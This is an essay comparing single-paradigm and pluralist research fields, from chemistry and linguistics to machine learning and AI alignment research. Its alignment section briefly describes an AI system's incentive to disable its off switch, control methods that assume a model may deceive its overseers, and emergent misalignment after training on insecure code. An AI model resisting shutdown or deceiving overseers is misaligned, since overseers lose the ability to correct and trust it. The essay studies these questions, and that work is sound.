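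The methods supported each other because they had little in common. A mistake about gas volumes would not explain why potassium drives out exactly half of the hydrogen from water. By the 1860s chemists had connected several of the systems through valency, the number of bonds that an atom can form, and most of them agreed on H₂O.

Chang's main example of interaction is the theory of ions, which finally explained why an electric current releases hydrogen and oxygen at separate wires. Jöns Jacob Berzelius contributed the idea that the parts of a compound carry opposite charges. Michael Faraday weakened the assumption that the wires pull these parts from a distance. In 1857 Rudolf Clausius argued that thermal motion keeps breaking some molecules apart, so a few charged fragments are always free.

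Svante Arrhenius combined these ideas in the 1880s. He proposed that salts and acids split into charged ions as soon as they dissolve, before anyone switches on a current. The current then only moves ions that are already there, and different ones react at each wire. His theory also explained why a given number of salt molecules lowers the freezing point of water almost twice as much as the same number of sugar molecules. Each unit of salt splits into two particles, while sugar stays whole.

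Chang claims that Arrhenius could not have made this breakthrough, at least not in the same form or by the same path, if one of the systems had held a monopoly. That qualification weakens the claim, because hardly any discovery could have happened by the same path if its history had been different. The stronger claim that a monopoly would have delayed the theory of ions is plausible but much harder to establish.

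The rival systems also hindered each other. Berzelius believed that atoms combine because their charges are opposite, so two oxygen atoms should repel each other. This gave his followers a reason to reject Avogadro's correct idea that oxygen atoms form pairs. Tolerance of rival systems kept that idea available for fifty years, but it also let most chemists ignore it until Stanislao Cannizzaro revived it around 1860.

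### Did chemists give up phlogiston too early?

Chang thinks that chemists should have kept the phlogiston theory for longer, alongside Lavoisier's. According to the phlogiston theory, metals resemble one another because they all contain phlogiston and their ores do not. Lavoisier's followers had no alternative explanation, and chemists didn't find a good one until they learned about electrons. Lavoisier also made some important mistakes, such as believing that all acids contain oxygen. In Chang's view, phlogiston chemists could have kept working on neglected questions and criticised such errors.

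Geoffrey Blumenthal and James Ladyman disagree, arguing in two papers from 2017 and 2018 that the phlogiston theories had developed serious problems by about 1790 and that chemists had good reasons to abandon them. They say supporters of the many versions could not agree on what phlogiston was or where it went in a reaction. If so, a policy of keeping the theory would have required someone to choose a version.

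Later history does not clearly support Chang either. In 1810, Humphry Davy showed that hydrochloric acid contains no oxygen, only about thirty years after Lavoisier proposed his theory of acids and without an organised school of phlogiston chemists to prompt him. But Davy was not simply a loyal follower of Lavoisier, since he had considered reviving a form of phlogiston a few years earlier, and one independent-minded chemist may have been as useful here as a rival school.

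Johann Ritter's theory is a better example of a rival that chemists dismissed too quickly. He thought that water was an element and that electricity turned it into hydrogen at one wire and oxygen at the other, which explained why the gases appeared in different places. Chang regards the rejection of this view as the one major exception to the tolerance of nineteenth-century electrochemists, and connects it with Lavoisier's victory. But Ritter was wrong about water, and it is not obvious what chemists lost by ignoring him.

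### Two fields that did well with one paradigm

Until the 1730s, Newton's mechanics had a rival in Descartes's theory, which many French scientists used to explain the planets' motion by whirlpools of invisible matter. For the next century and a half it had almost none. In 1747 the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut calculated how fast the long axis of the moon's orbit should turn, and got only about half the observed rate. He announced that Newton's law of gravity needed an extra term. Two years later he found that he had simplified the calculation too much and that the original law gave the right answer.

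Astronomers would have wasted their effort if they had responded to the anomaly by developing rival laws of gravity. Clairaut instead applied the same methods to Halley's comet and predicted its return in 1759 to within about a month. Engineers still use Newton's mechanics to send spacecraft to other planets.

The theory was nevertheless wrong about very high speeds, strong gravity and the interior of atoms. Astronomers waited 56 years for an explanation of Mercury's orbit, but the wait did little practical harm because the theory's errors were small. Physicists in 1850 could have cited mechanics as proof that a field can manage without rival paradigms, and the evidence at the time would have supported them.

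Comparative linguists reconstruct lost languages by looking for regular correspondences between related ones. Latin *p* often corresponds to English *f*, as in *pater* and *father*, *t* to *th*, as in *tres* and *three*, and *c* to *h*, as in *cornu* and *horn*. Jacob Grimm described the pattern in 1822. It had many exceptions, such as the Gothic word for "father", which has a *d* where the rule predicts the *th* found in the Gothic word for "brother".

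In the 1870s Karl Verner explained these exceptions without giving up the method. He noticed that the related Sanskrit word for "brother" is accented on the first syllable and the one for "father" on the second. The *th* had become *d* where the accent did not come immediately before it. The exceptions followed a second rule, and linguists became more confident that sound changes are regular.

The method's best success was a prediction Ferdinand de Saussure made in 1879. To explain some puzzling patterns in the vowels, he proposed that the ancestor of most European languages had contained sounds that had vanished from every descendant then known. Scholars later deciphered Hittite, an ancient language of what is now Turkey, and in 1927 Jerzy Kuryłowicz pointed out that it had a consonant in several of the places where Saussure's theory required one.

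Linguists did have to correct one assumption, that a family tree could fully represent the history of languages. August Schleicher had drawn such a tree in the 1850s, but a tree leaves out changes that spread between neighbouring languages. In 1872, Johannes Schmidt proposed that changes spread outwards like waves. Linguists now use both models, and comparing sounds is still the basis of the field.

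Both fields made predictions precise enough to fail visibly, as Kuhn's defence of commitment suggests they should. An astronomer could compare a calculated date with the arrival of a comet, and a linguist could check a reconstructed sound against a newly deciphered text. Alzheimer's researchers had to wait years for the results of each large trial, and when a drug failed they could blame the drug, the dose or the choice of patients rather than their hypothesis.

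### The cases side by side

| Field | How dominant was the paradigm? | What was wrong? | Did a rival exist? | How long did correction take? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's research | Dominant in late-stage drug development | Still disputed; clearing amyloid does not stop the decline | Several, less developed | Over a decade so far |
| Macroeconomics | Dominant in leading universities | Most models left out banks and default | Yes, inside and outside the framework | About 3 years after the crash |
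| Chemistry: formula of water | Several competing systems | Many chemists used HO | Yes | About 50 years |
| Chemistry: electrolysis | Several competing systems | Chemists thought the current had to split molecules | Yes | Over 80 years |
| Newtonian mechanics | Almost total from about 1750 | Fails for high speeds, strong gravity and atoms | Hardly any | 56 years for Mercury's orbit |
| Comparative linguistics | Almost total | The family tree left out mixing | Yes, as a supplement | About 20 years |

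The last column does not show that pluralism slows a field down, even though the two chemical problems are among the slowest. Nobody could observe atoms or ions directly in 1810, while economists after 2008 could observe a crisis and had a published model to extend. The periods also start from different kinds of events: an anomaly for Mercury, a disaster for macroeconomics and Dalton's guess for water. If the period for macroeconomics started with Minsky's warnings in the 1960s, the correction would have taken over forty years.

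The table counts against a simple rule that fields with one paradigm fail and fields with several do well. How quickly and clearly researchers find out that they are wrong may be a better predictor in these six cases, though six other cases might show a different pattern.

### Famous cases and missing comparisons

Joseph Pitt (2001) described the general problem as a dilemma. A philosopher who starts with a thesis will choose cases that illustrate it, and one who starts with a case has no good reason to generalise from it. Writers on pluralism mostly start with the thesis, and cite ulcer research or neural networks in machine learning because a neglected approach won in each case.

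An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 800 specialties have a single paradigm and 200 have several, and a tenth of each kind make a serious and lasting mistake. Having several paradigms makes no difference to the failure rate, but 80 of the 100 failures are in single-paradigm specialties because there are more of them. If historians then write about half of those 80, which tend to have a vindicated outsider as the hero, and only a tenth of the other 20, readers will know of 42 failures. Forty of them, or 95 per cent, will be from single-paradigm specialties.

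A history based on famous cases can also miss the benefits of pluralism. When a rival school exposes an error within two years, nothing dramatic happens, so few historians write about it.

In the 1980s Larry Laudan and several colleagues tried to use historical cases more systematically. They extracted specific claims about scientific change from the writings of Kuhn, Lakatos, Feyerabend and others, and asked historians to test them against particular episodes. The results appeared in 1988 as *Scrutinizing Science*. Stating the claims in advance made it harder to change a thesis to suit a case, but the episodes were not a random sample, so they could not show how often any pattern of change occurs.

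Even with a random sample, nobody could observe how a field would have developed under a different distribution of effort. Critics of the amyloid hypothesis have to compare the actual history of Alzheimer's research with a hypothetical one in which funders spent more on tau or infection in the 1990s. Several antibodies against tau later failed in trials, so earlier spending on them might have achieved little. The tau drug diranersen looks more promising, but it belongs to a class of drugs that first reached patients with a disease of the nervous system in 2016. More money for tau research in 1995 could not have produced that drug, although it might have sped up the technique's development or taught researchers more about tau.

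The same uncertainty applies to the successes. Mechanics did well with one paradigm, but an eighteenth-century rival might have led to relativity sooner. Very few people believe this, partly because the mathematics and measurements Einstein relied on did not exist yet. Their judgement is reasonable, but it depends on a view of what was possible at the time, and people disagree about that in the harder cases.

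Studies that compare many small specialties, such as the studies of scientists' deaths and drug-gene claims, avoid some of these problems because nobody chose the specialties for their fame. But they cover short periods, and none includes a change of paradigm. To test the claim about whole fields, researchers could rate a random sample of specialties now on how much each depends on one set of assumptions, publish the ratings, and check twenty or thirty years later which specialties have found serious errors and how long they took to recover.

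## What does the history of machine learning show?

Few AI researchers worked on neural networks in the 1970s, but since about 2013 most have. Pluralists cite the earlier neglect as a warning against dropping unpopular ideas, while people who favour concentrating on one approach point to what the field has achieved since the shift.

A neural network consists of many simple connected units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and sends a signal if the total is high enough. Researchers train the network by showing it examples and adjusting the weights when it makes mistakes. From the 1950s to the 1980s the main alternative was symbolic AI, in which programmers wrote explicit rules for a computer to follow.

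### What Minsky and Papert proved

In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, developed a neural network called the perceptron with money from the US Navy. The basic version had one layer of adjustable weights. Its training procedure would always find weights that did a task if such weights existed. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, which proved that no such weights exist for some simple tasks.

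The simplest example is a unit that should respond only when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Suppose the inputs have weights w₁ and w₂, and the unit responds when the weights of the inputs that are on add up to more than θ. It must respond to either input alone, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than θ. It must not respond when both inputs are off, so θ cannot be negative. But then w₁ + w₂ is also greater than θ, so the unit wrongly responds when both inputs are on.

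The book's proofs also covered perceptrons with fixed detectors that each examined part of an image. Such a perceptron can tell whether the number of dark points in the image is odd or even only if at least one detector examines every point. To tell whether a figure is in one piece, it needs detectors that examine more points as the image gets larger.

A second layer of units solves the problem for two inputs. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and a third turns on when the first is on and the second is off. Researchers knew this in the 1960s, but they had no good way to train such a network because they could not work out how much each weight in the earlier layer had contributed to a wrong answer. Minsky and Papert offered an "intuitive judgement" that extending the perceptron to more layers would be sterile, but they did not prove that the training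 problem was insoluble, and they said that someone should investigate.

*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes how neural network researchers replied to the proofs. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, pointed out that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either. Bernard Widrow, who had built neural networks at Stanford, thought the proofs were largely irrelevant because his group had been working on more complicated networks. Both had a point, but neither could say how to train the more complicated networks.

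### Why did support collapse?

According to the popular story, Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* ended research on neural networks. Minsky encouraged this view by telling an interviewer that thousands of papers on perceptrons had appeared before the book and that it "put a stop to those". Papert (1988) was less comfortable with it and remarked that the standard history gave him a role in a fairy tale.

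The dates don't fit well with the story that Minsky and Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* caused the decline of neural network research. By 1969 Widrow had already spent several years applying his methods to antennas and telephone systems. A group at the Stanford Research Institute had lost the funding for its neural network in 1966 and turned to robotics. Rosenblatt was still planning a perceptron that could see, hear and speak, but he could not find the money for it. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Navy's research office, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more funding well before the book came out. The Navy office gave grants of about $40,000 or $50,000. The Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, could give millions, but it had chosen symbolic AI.

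The arguments in *Perceptrons* may have hurt neural network research before the book was published, because Minsky had been debating Rosenblatt at conferences since the late 1950s. Papert later admitted that he and Minsky had wanted to stop money and effort from going to neural networks.

Olazaran argues that the evidence did not force the field to abandon neural networks. He thinks symbolic AI came to look superior because its supporters had won the dispute, with help from funders and from rapid progress in digital computers. His interviews support a more modest conclusion. The proofs were a poor reason to give up on networks with several layers, but funders had a better reason, since the existing machines did little and nobody knew how to train more capable ones. That justified smaller budgets but not dropping the approach altogether, since in Kitcher's model even an approach that is unlikely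 to succeed can deserve a few researchers.

### Pluralism or luck?

A few people continued to study neural networks, including Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, David Willshaw and Geoffrey Hinton in Britain, Stephen Grossberg and James Anderson in the United States, and Kunihiko Fukushima and Shun-ichi Amari in Japan. Much of this research moved towards neuroscience and psychology, away from the main centres of AI. Neural networks therefore survived largely because researchers in other disciplines and countries had their own reasons to study them, not because anyone had kept them going as a backup for symbolic AI.

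In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how to train neural networks with several layers using backpropagation, which works backwards from the error in the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. Paul Werbos had described the method in 1974, but few people had noticed. Without the small groups that kept working on neural networks through the 1970s, the revival would have had fewer people and ideas to draw on.

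Interest in neural networks faded again in the late 1990s, when other methods were easier to train. It returned in 2012, when the network AlexNet won an image-recognition contest. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) notes that AlexNet's design was almost the same as a 1989 network's. AlexNet had 60 million weights, compared with about 10,000 in the older network, and its developers could train it because they used graphics cards designed for video games.

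Progress in neural networks depended heavily on hardware, as a rough calculation shows. AlexNet took about six days to train. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, the same money would have bought about three million times less computing power in 1969, and the training would have taken about 50,000 years. More support in the 1970s might have produced backpropagation and useful small networks ten years earlier, but it could not have produced AlexNet. The field needed luck as well as pluralism, because the people who kept working on neural networks could not have known that the video game industry would make them practical.

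### How benchmarks helped neural networks, then their rivals' decline

Hardware made large networks possible, but researchers also needed a reason to believe in them. They got it from a benchmark, a shared test for comparing methods. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists the four parts of a benchmark: a task, a dataset split into training and test examples, a way of scoring, and a public ranking.

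Koch and Peterson trace the practice to DARPA. Early AI had several rival schools, but their members had no agreed way to settle disputes and mostly worked apart. Funding collapsed in the late 1980s after their systems failed to live up to the publicity. DARPA had meanwhile begun organising contests in speech recognition. In the first, in 1987, a statistical method of a kind linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering" narrowly beat a system of hand-written rules, and it won easily the next year.

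This early period is a problem for pluralists, because the field had many approaches but made little progress. Longino's requirement of shared standards helps explain why. Once researchers from different schools had to evaluate their methods on the same test, supporters of an unpopular approach could use their results to win an argument they had been losing for years.

Benchmarks also helped neural networks gain acceptance. In the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, the neural network AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), recalls a stigma around deep learning, the use of networks with many layers. He thinks the community might have taken many more years to accept it without such benchmarks.

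Benchmarks later made it harder for other approaches to compete, because most benchmarks scored only accuracy. Suppose one method reaches 90 per cent accuracy after a thousand examples and 92 per cent after a million, while another reaches 60 per cent and then 97. Researchers once published graphs of accuracy against the number of examples. Such a graph would show that the first method is far better when data are scarce, but a typical benchmark table shows only that the second scored 97. Large neural networks do well on these benchmarks because they keep improving with more data and computing power. Researchers who need a top score to publish have good reason to start from the current best method and make a small change.

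Koch and Peterson looked for the effect in 90,000 papers published at 14 leading AI conferences between 1993 and 2018. Research on deep learning grew very rapidly from 2013, while research on the other approaches they tracked stayed roughly level. The older approaches therefore lost most of their share of the field but little of their output. This leaves the field better able to recover than if everyone had switched, but nearly all the growth went to one approach.

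Even the rankings may be less reliable than they look. *Position* (2026), which argues that machine-learning research should focus on ideas, cites evidence that the winner often depends on the choice of test. Random differences between training runs can also exceed the reported improvement.

### Hardware and the narrowing of research

In a 2021 essay, Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, used the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Graphics cards can do the same simple calculation on thousands of numbers at once. Training a neural network consists mostly of such calculations, so these cards made it much faster, while many other methods gained less.

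On this account, a lack of suitable hardware held neural networks back for decades, and it still holds some kinds back. Neurons in the brain respond to brief pulses and do little when nothing changes. Artificial versions that imitate this can use much less energy. Researchers have studied them since the 1990s, but standard hardware is badly suited to running them.

Suiting the hardware is a real advantage, since a method that nobody can run is of little use. But companies now design chips for methods that are already successful. This creates a form of lock-in, where past success affects which ideas researchers can practically test.

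Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos (2020) analysed the topics of preprints to measure whether AI research had narrowed. They found that the variety of topics had stopped increasing in recent years, even though the field was growing quickly. This is evidence of stagnation more than of collapse. Research involving companies was less varied and more influential than academic research, and it concentrated on methods that need a lot of data and computing power.

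*From inference to prediction* (2026) reports that since 2015 the use of deep learning has grown faster than total scientific output in the health, life, physical and social sciences. The use of linear and logistic regression, older statistical methods that researchers often use to estimate how one factor affects another, has stagnated or grown more slowly than output. These figures cover the methods scientists use, so they don't update the earlier measurements of AI research itself, but they suggest that a fault in deep learning would now affect many more fields.

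### The case against unifying around transformers

Within deep learning, researchers have converged on the transformer, a design Google introduced for translation in 2017. It compares each word in a passage with the others to determine which are relevant to it. Transformers now underlie most large language models, and researchers also use them for images, speech and proteins.

Many researchers welcomed this convergence as a kind of unification. In *Should attention be all we need?*, Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) find that most of the reasons for valuing unity in physics and biology do not apply to machine learning.

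One reason is that different things may be made of the same stuff. Physicists expect a few laws to cover a great deal because all matter consists of the same kinds of particles. The equivalent claim in AI would be that transformers share the brain's basic structure. But their designers were not trying to imitate the brain, and transformers have outperformed an older kind of network inspired by the visual cortex.

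Unity can also bring explanation, as when the kinetic theory showed why several separate gas laws hold. Nobody has a comparable explanation of why transformers work on both sentences and photographs. A single large model might use the same mechanism for both, or separate mechanisms that happen to share a design.

A third reason is simplicity, though one enormous model is not obviously simpler than the ten small ones it replaces. Fishman and Hancox-Li accept that shared tools have a more practical benefit, since researchers can read each other's papers and borrow techniques. This is a good reason to share a tool, but not to believe it is the right one.

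Advocates of pluralism worry mainly about path dependence. Researchers have spent years developing software for neural networks and learning how to make them work. Someone who wants to recognise images by another method has to compete without any of this, so a fair comparison is difficult. For example, transformers overtook convolutional networks, an older kind of neural network, at image recognition. When researchers gave a convolutional network some of the same engineering improvements, it became competitive again, which showed that part of the transformers' lead had come from those improvements.

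Fishman and Hancox-Li conclude that the only way to find out whether another approach would do better is to invest a similar amount in it. No field could afford to do this for every idea. Funders could compare approaches cheaply at a small scale, but neural networks would have failed such a test in 2005 because their advantage appeared only with large amounts of data and computing power. A better test might be whether an approach keeps improving as its budget grows, even if it starts well behind.

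They also worry that scientists who rely on machine learning will find it harder to triangulate results with independent methods if every usable method is a transformer. The alternatives don't have to be as accurate as the best method, but they have to be accurate enough to be informative. Even then, two methods that learn from the same data may both repeat its errors.

### What have the gains from concentration shown?

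The strongest reply to these worries is that the field's concentration on large neural networks has coincided with rapid progress. By 2017 the best error rate in the ImageNet contest had fallen to about 2 per cent. In a regular contest to predict the shapes of proteins, the top entrant's typical score on the hardest proteins rose from about 40 out of 100 in 2016 to 87 in 2020, when Google DeepMind's AlphaFold won. In July 2025 experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

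Koch and Peterson criticize the concentration, but they regard these gains as a serious challenge to the belief that progress requires free exploration. The early theorists wanted general AI, but progress towards it came from engineers pursuing narrow, measurable goals. Concentration also makes economic sense when a single training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, because ten runs at a tenth of the size may not produce the same abilities. This resembles the case in Kitcher's model where an approach needs nearly everyone in the field working on it.

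But the gains don't show that the field needed to put so little into alternatives. One per cent of a billion-dollar training budget would fund a small research group for several years and would hardly slow the main project. Whether it would be well spent depends on how likely the group is to find something useful, and the success of neural networks is little evidence either way.

The gains are even weaker evidence that the field would notice a serious fault. A fault in neural networks that affects none of the examples in a benchmark would not lower their scores on it, so we could not detect the fault from any number of record scores.

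John Zech and colleagues (2018) found a fault of this kind in networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. About 34 per cent of the X-rays from one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent of those from another. Networks could identify the hospital more than 99.9 per cent of the time, so they could score well partly by recognising where an X-ray came from. Testing on new patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed this. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied the training data.

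Zech and his colleagues discovered the problem by using a different test and did not need a rival to neural networks. In 2013, about a year after AlexNet's victory, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes to a photograph too small for people to see could make a network misidentify it. Both cases support Kuhn's view that researchers can find faults in their own paradigm. Fixing them has been harder. Ten years after Szegedy's paper, researchers could make networks more resistant to such changes but had no general remedy.

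Researchers also disagree about what the benchmarks measure. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) argues that researchers who believe in a single general intelligence see steady improvement across many tests as progress towards it, while those who think intelligence consists of many separate abilities see systems getting better at particular tests. More scores of the same kind are unlikely to settle this disagreement, but the two views lead to different expectations about unfamiliar tasks. Researchers could test the views by choosing tasks unlike any existing benchmark and recording their predictions before trying the systems.

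## Is AI alignment research dominated by one paradigm?

Most alignment researchers now study large language models, so their field has inherited machine learning's concentration on one kind of system. But they disagree about how to make these models safe and whether the field has a paradigm. Some call the field preparadigmatic, while others complain that it is a monoculture.

### The main approaches

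AI companies align their language models mainly by training them on feedback. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes two answers to the same question and a person chooses the better one. The developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r. They treat the chance that people will prefer answer A to answer B as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

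If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the predicted chance that a person will prefer A is 73 per cent, and if it scores two points more, the chance is 88 per cent. The developers adjust the reward model until its predictions fit people's choices, then train the language model to write answers that score highly. In a cheaper version, another AI system compares the answers using written principles. Either way, the model learns to produce what the judge prefers. If the judge can't spot a certain kind of mistake, the training doesn't discourage it.

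Researchers on scalable oversight try to help people supervise systems whose work they cannot check by themselves. In one method, debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge. If one claims that a 10,000-line program is safe, the other only has to point to a dangerous line, and the judge only has to check that line. The method depends on true claims being easier to defend than false ones. In another method, weak-to-strong generalisation, researchers use a weaker model to supervise a stronger one and study where the supervision fails.

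Interpretability researchers look inside the network. Some try to work out the algorithm it uses. Others build simple detectors, called probes, by recording the network's internal signals while it processes true and false statements and finding a pattern that separates the two. They then look for that pattern when the network processes new text. A good probe could show that the network is giving an answer it represents internally as false. But the probe may have picked up some other difference between the two sets of statements, much as the networks that read chest X-rays learned to recognise the hospital.

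Agent foundations is more mathematical. Its researchers try to define ideas such as "agent" and "goal" precisely enough to prove things about systems that don't exist yet. One problem they study is how to keep a system from disabling its off switch. Suppose a system acts to maximise its expected score, finishing a task earns 10 points, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the operators will switch it off first. It can expect 8 points if it leaves the switch alone and 10 if it disables it. Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or turn it off despite this incentive, and they have found it hard to specify a goal that reliably makes a system corrigible.

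Another group wants to build systems that are safe from the start. In guaranteed-safe AI, people would write a formal definition of safe behaviour and a mathematical model of the system's surroundings. The system could take an action only if a proof showed that it met the definition. The proof would ensure safety only if the definition and the model were accurate. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

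Some safety researchers work on problems other than aligning the model. AI control researchers assume the model may be trying to deceive them and look for ways to get useful work from it safely, for instance by having a weaker but more trustworthy model check its output. Evaluators test what models can do and how they behave.

### Is there a paradigm yet?

Jan Kirchner and colleagues (2022), who describe AI alignment research as preparadigmatic, collected the field's papers and forum posts and analysed them by computer. They found that the field was growing rapidly and that several subfields were emerging in parallel.

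Adam Shimi explained in 2021 why alignment researchers had so little agreement on what counts as evidence. They were trying to solve a problem in AI systems that did not exist yet, so they could not test a solution on those systems, and they might get only one chance to use it. Experiments on existing systems were useful only if the results would carry over to future ones. Shimi concluded that the field needed every way of producing knowledge it could find, including some that scientists and engineers would consider strange.

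One of Shimi's examples is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops tracking what people want once someone optimises it hard enough. A runner who always wears the same shoes could measure her running by counting how often she puts them on. If she tried to maximise that count, she would put them on over and over instead of running. Alignment researchers use the law to argue that an AI system with a slightly wrong goal could do great harm. Some critics object that people's values keep changing, so there is no fixed goal for a measure to diverge from. Shimi suggests a reply from theoretical computer science, where researchers often prove that a problem is hard by showing that an easier version of it is hard. If changing values are harder to capture in a measure than fixed ones, the difficulty that Goodhart's law identifies for fixed values applies to changing ones too.

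Shimi admits that people dispute whether the moving target is harder, but the example still shows why the field has trouble settling arguments. A theorist may find this reasoning illuminating while an engineer may see no evidence in it, and they have no agreed standard to appeal to.

Researchers now have much more capable systems to experiment on, and parts of the field have begun to look like Kuhn's normal science. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure computer code without warning the user. The model also began to give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. Other researchers quickly took up this effect, which they call emergent misalignment. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field, lists 17 publications on it from a single year. Kuhn thought a model example should attract followers and leave them plenty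 of puzzles, and Betley's experiment did both.

Researchers also agree to some extent on what needs doing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the development of trustworthy systems into specifying what the system is for, building it and verifying that it works as specified. These headings are broad enough to apply to building a bridge, so researchers can accept them all and still disagree about whether anyone knows how to specify or verify what an advanced AI system will do.

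### A monoculture of ideas

The complaint about monoculture was originally about researchers and what they had read. Many early alignment researchers came to the subject through the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* or the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, and some expected newcomers to absorb this work before joining discussions. This saved them from repeatedly answering the same beginners' objections, but people who start from the same few texts are also more likely to make the same mistakes.

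Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, found one possible mistake of this kind. He argued that the classic accounts of AI risk did not properly distinguish a sudden jump to human-level AI from one from there to superintelligence. They contained arguments for the second jump but assumed the first, which made a sudden catastrophe seem more likely than the arguments justified. Longino worried about unnoticed assumptions of this sort, although someone inside the community found this one.

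Some researchers deny that the field was ever so uniform. One who had worked at OpenAI recalled that they had started working on AI safety before reading *Superintelligence* and had disliked the approach of Yudkowsky's institute. This researcher came from numerical computing and was used to asking how a method behaves when its calculations contain small errors. Others pointed out that Stuart Russell, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who all influenced the field's direction, accepted only parts of what Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written.

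These replies refute the claim that everyone thought alike. They are weaker evidence about the typical newcomer, because people who arrive with their own views are more likely to become prominent. The researcher from OpenAI also thought many classic arguments needed only minor repairs, and had learned a lot from Christiano. The two camps were therefore closer than they might have been if they had worked apart.

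A more recent version of the complaint is about methods. A researcher may reject everything Yudkowsky wrote and still use tools that work only on current language models. The number of people working on each approach gives some idea of how common this is.

### How many people work on each approach?

Arb Research divides technical AI safety into about 70 research agendas and estimates the full-time staff for most of them. The figures below cover the year to November 2025.

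| Approach | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Training on feedback and related methods ("iterative alignment") | More than 500 |
| Interpretability: working out a network's algorithm | 100–200 |
| Interpretability: separating its signals into distinct concepts | 50–100 |
| Testing what models can do | 100 or more |
| Attacking models to find their faults | 100 or more |
| Filters and monitors for models in use | 100 or more |
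| Monitoring a model's written reasoning | 10–100 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from models ("unlearning") | 10–50 |
| AI control | 5–50 |
| Scalable oversight: weak-to-strong generalisation | 2–20 |
| Scalable oversight: debate | No estimate |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | 10–100 |
| Scientist AI | 1–10 |
| Agent foundations | No estimate |

These are rough guesses. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. Its staff tried to include early, hard-to-describe work but think they mostly missed it. One person can count towards several agendas, so the rows do not add up to a total for the field. Someone from AE Studio, a company with its own alignment agenda, found that the review listed three of the company's publications under titles that did not exist.

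Even so, the difference between the largest and smallest groups is too big to be explained by counting errors. At the top of their estimated ranges, the review's eight theoretical agendas other than agent foundations would have 73 people in total, and fewer if anyone was counted under more than one agenda.

The more serious difficulty is deciding whom to count in the first row, iterative alignment. It covers the teams that continue training commercial chatbots after their initial training, whose work also makes the products more useful. A separate count from September 2025 found about 620 people working on technical AI safety at 68 organisations. It included only 15 people from OpenAI and 40 from Anthropic, so it must have left out most of these teams. If we add 500 people for them, iterative alignment makes up roughly 45 per cent of the field. If we don't, it is one approach among many,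 and interpretability and evaluation are among the largest. In either case, agent foundations has only about eight people at three active organisations.

Arb Research lists 43 publications for iterative alignment and 65 for the nine theoretical agendas, although far fewer people work on the latter. One likely reason is that a theorist can post an idea on a forum within days, while staff at a company may never publish their work. The field therefore looks much more varied when judged by its reading lists than by the number of people working on each agenda.

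Researchers are also spread unevenly across problems. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), the website for the same project, matches the agendas to the problems they might solve, with 24 for specifying human values and only six for corrigibility. Corrigibility is not necessarily neglected, since one good approach might be enough, but fewer people would notice if all six agendas were mistaken.

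### Companies and funders

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares the publications of leading AI companies and universities from January 2020 to March 2025. Credit for joint papers was divided among the contributing institutions. By this count, companies produced 255 papers on safety and reliability and universities produced 438. The companies' share was therefore 37 per cent, compared with 29 per cent of all papers on generative AI. Their safety research concentrated on alignment and testing, with little on policy or the risks that appear after a product's release.

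The companies probably have more influence than their share of papers suggests, because they choose the training methods for chatbots that millions of people use. But safety research is a small part of what they do. Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5 per cent of the staff at each of five large AI companies, and less than 1 per cent at one of them.

Outside the companies, much of the money comes from one philanthropic organisation, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Arb Research does not add up grants in its review, but it lists funders for nearly 60 agendas, including Coefficient Giving for about 25. Coefficient Giving also paid for the review. Arb Research lists no funder for most of the theoretical agendas, but this may mean little, since it also lists none for one of the largest branches of interpretability.

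A dominant funder can still support varied research. In 2025 Open Philanthropy offered $40 million for work in 21 areas of technical safety, a wider range than many smaller funders could afford. But people with similar views may end up judging all the proposals. In biomedicine, Azoulay and colleagues found some signs that outsiders entered a subfield less readily when a star scientist's collaborators held more of the subfield's funding. Nobody has measured this in alignment, and the field may be too young to do so.

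### Critics of the field's culture

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group of people who share beliefs about what matters and how to find things out. They examined the community's career advice, web forums, forecasts, research and prize competitions, which in their account reinforce one another. A student might learn about the risks on a forum, get advice from a sympathetic careers organisation and then enter a competition on a problem the community considers important. Ahmed and colleagues trace many of these beliefs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and to its interest in threats to humanity's survival.

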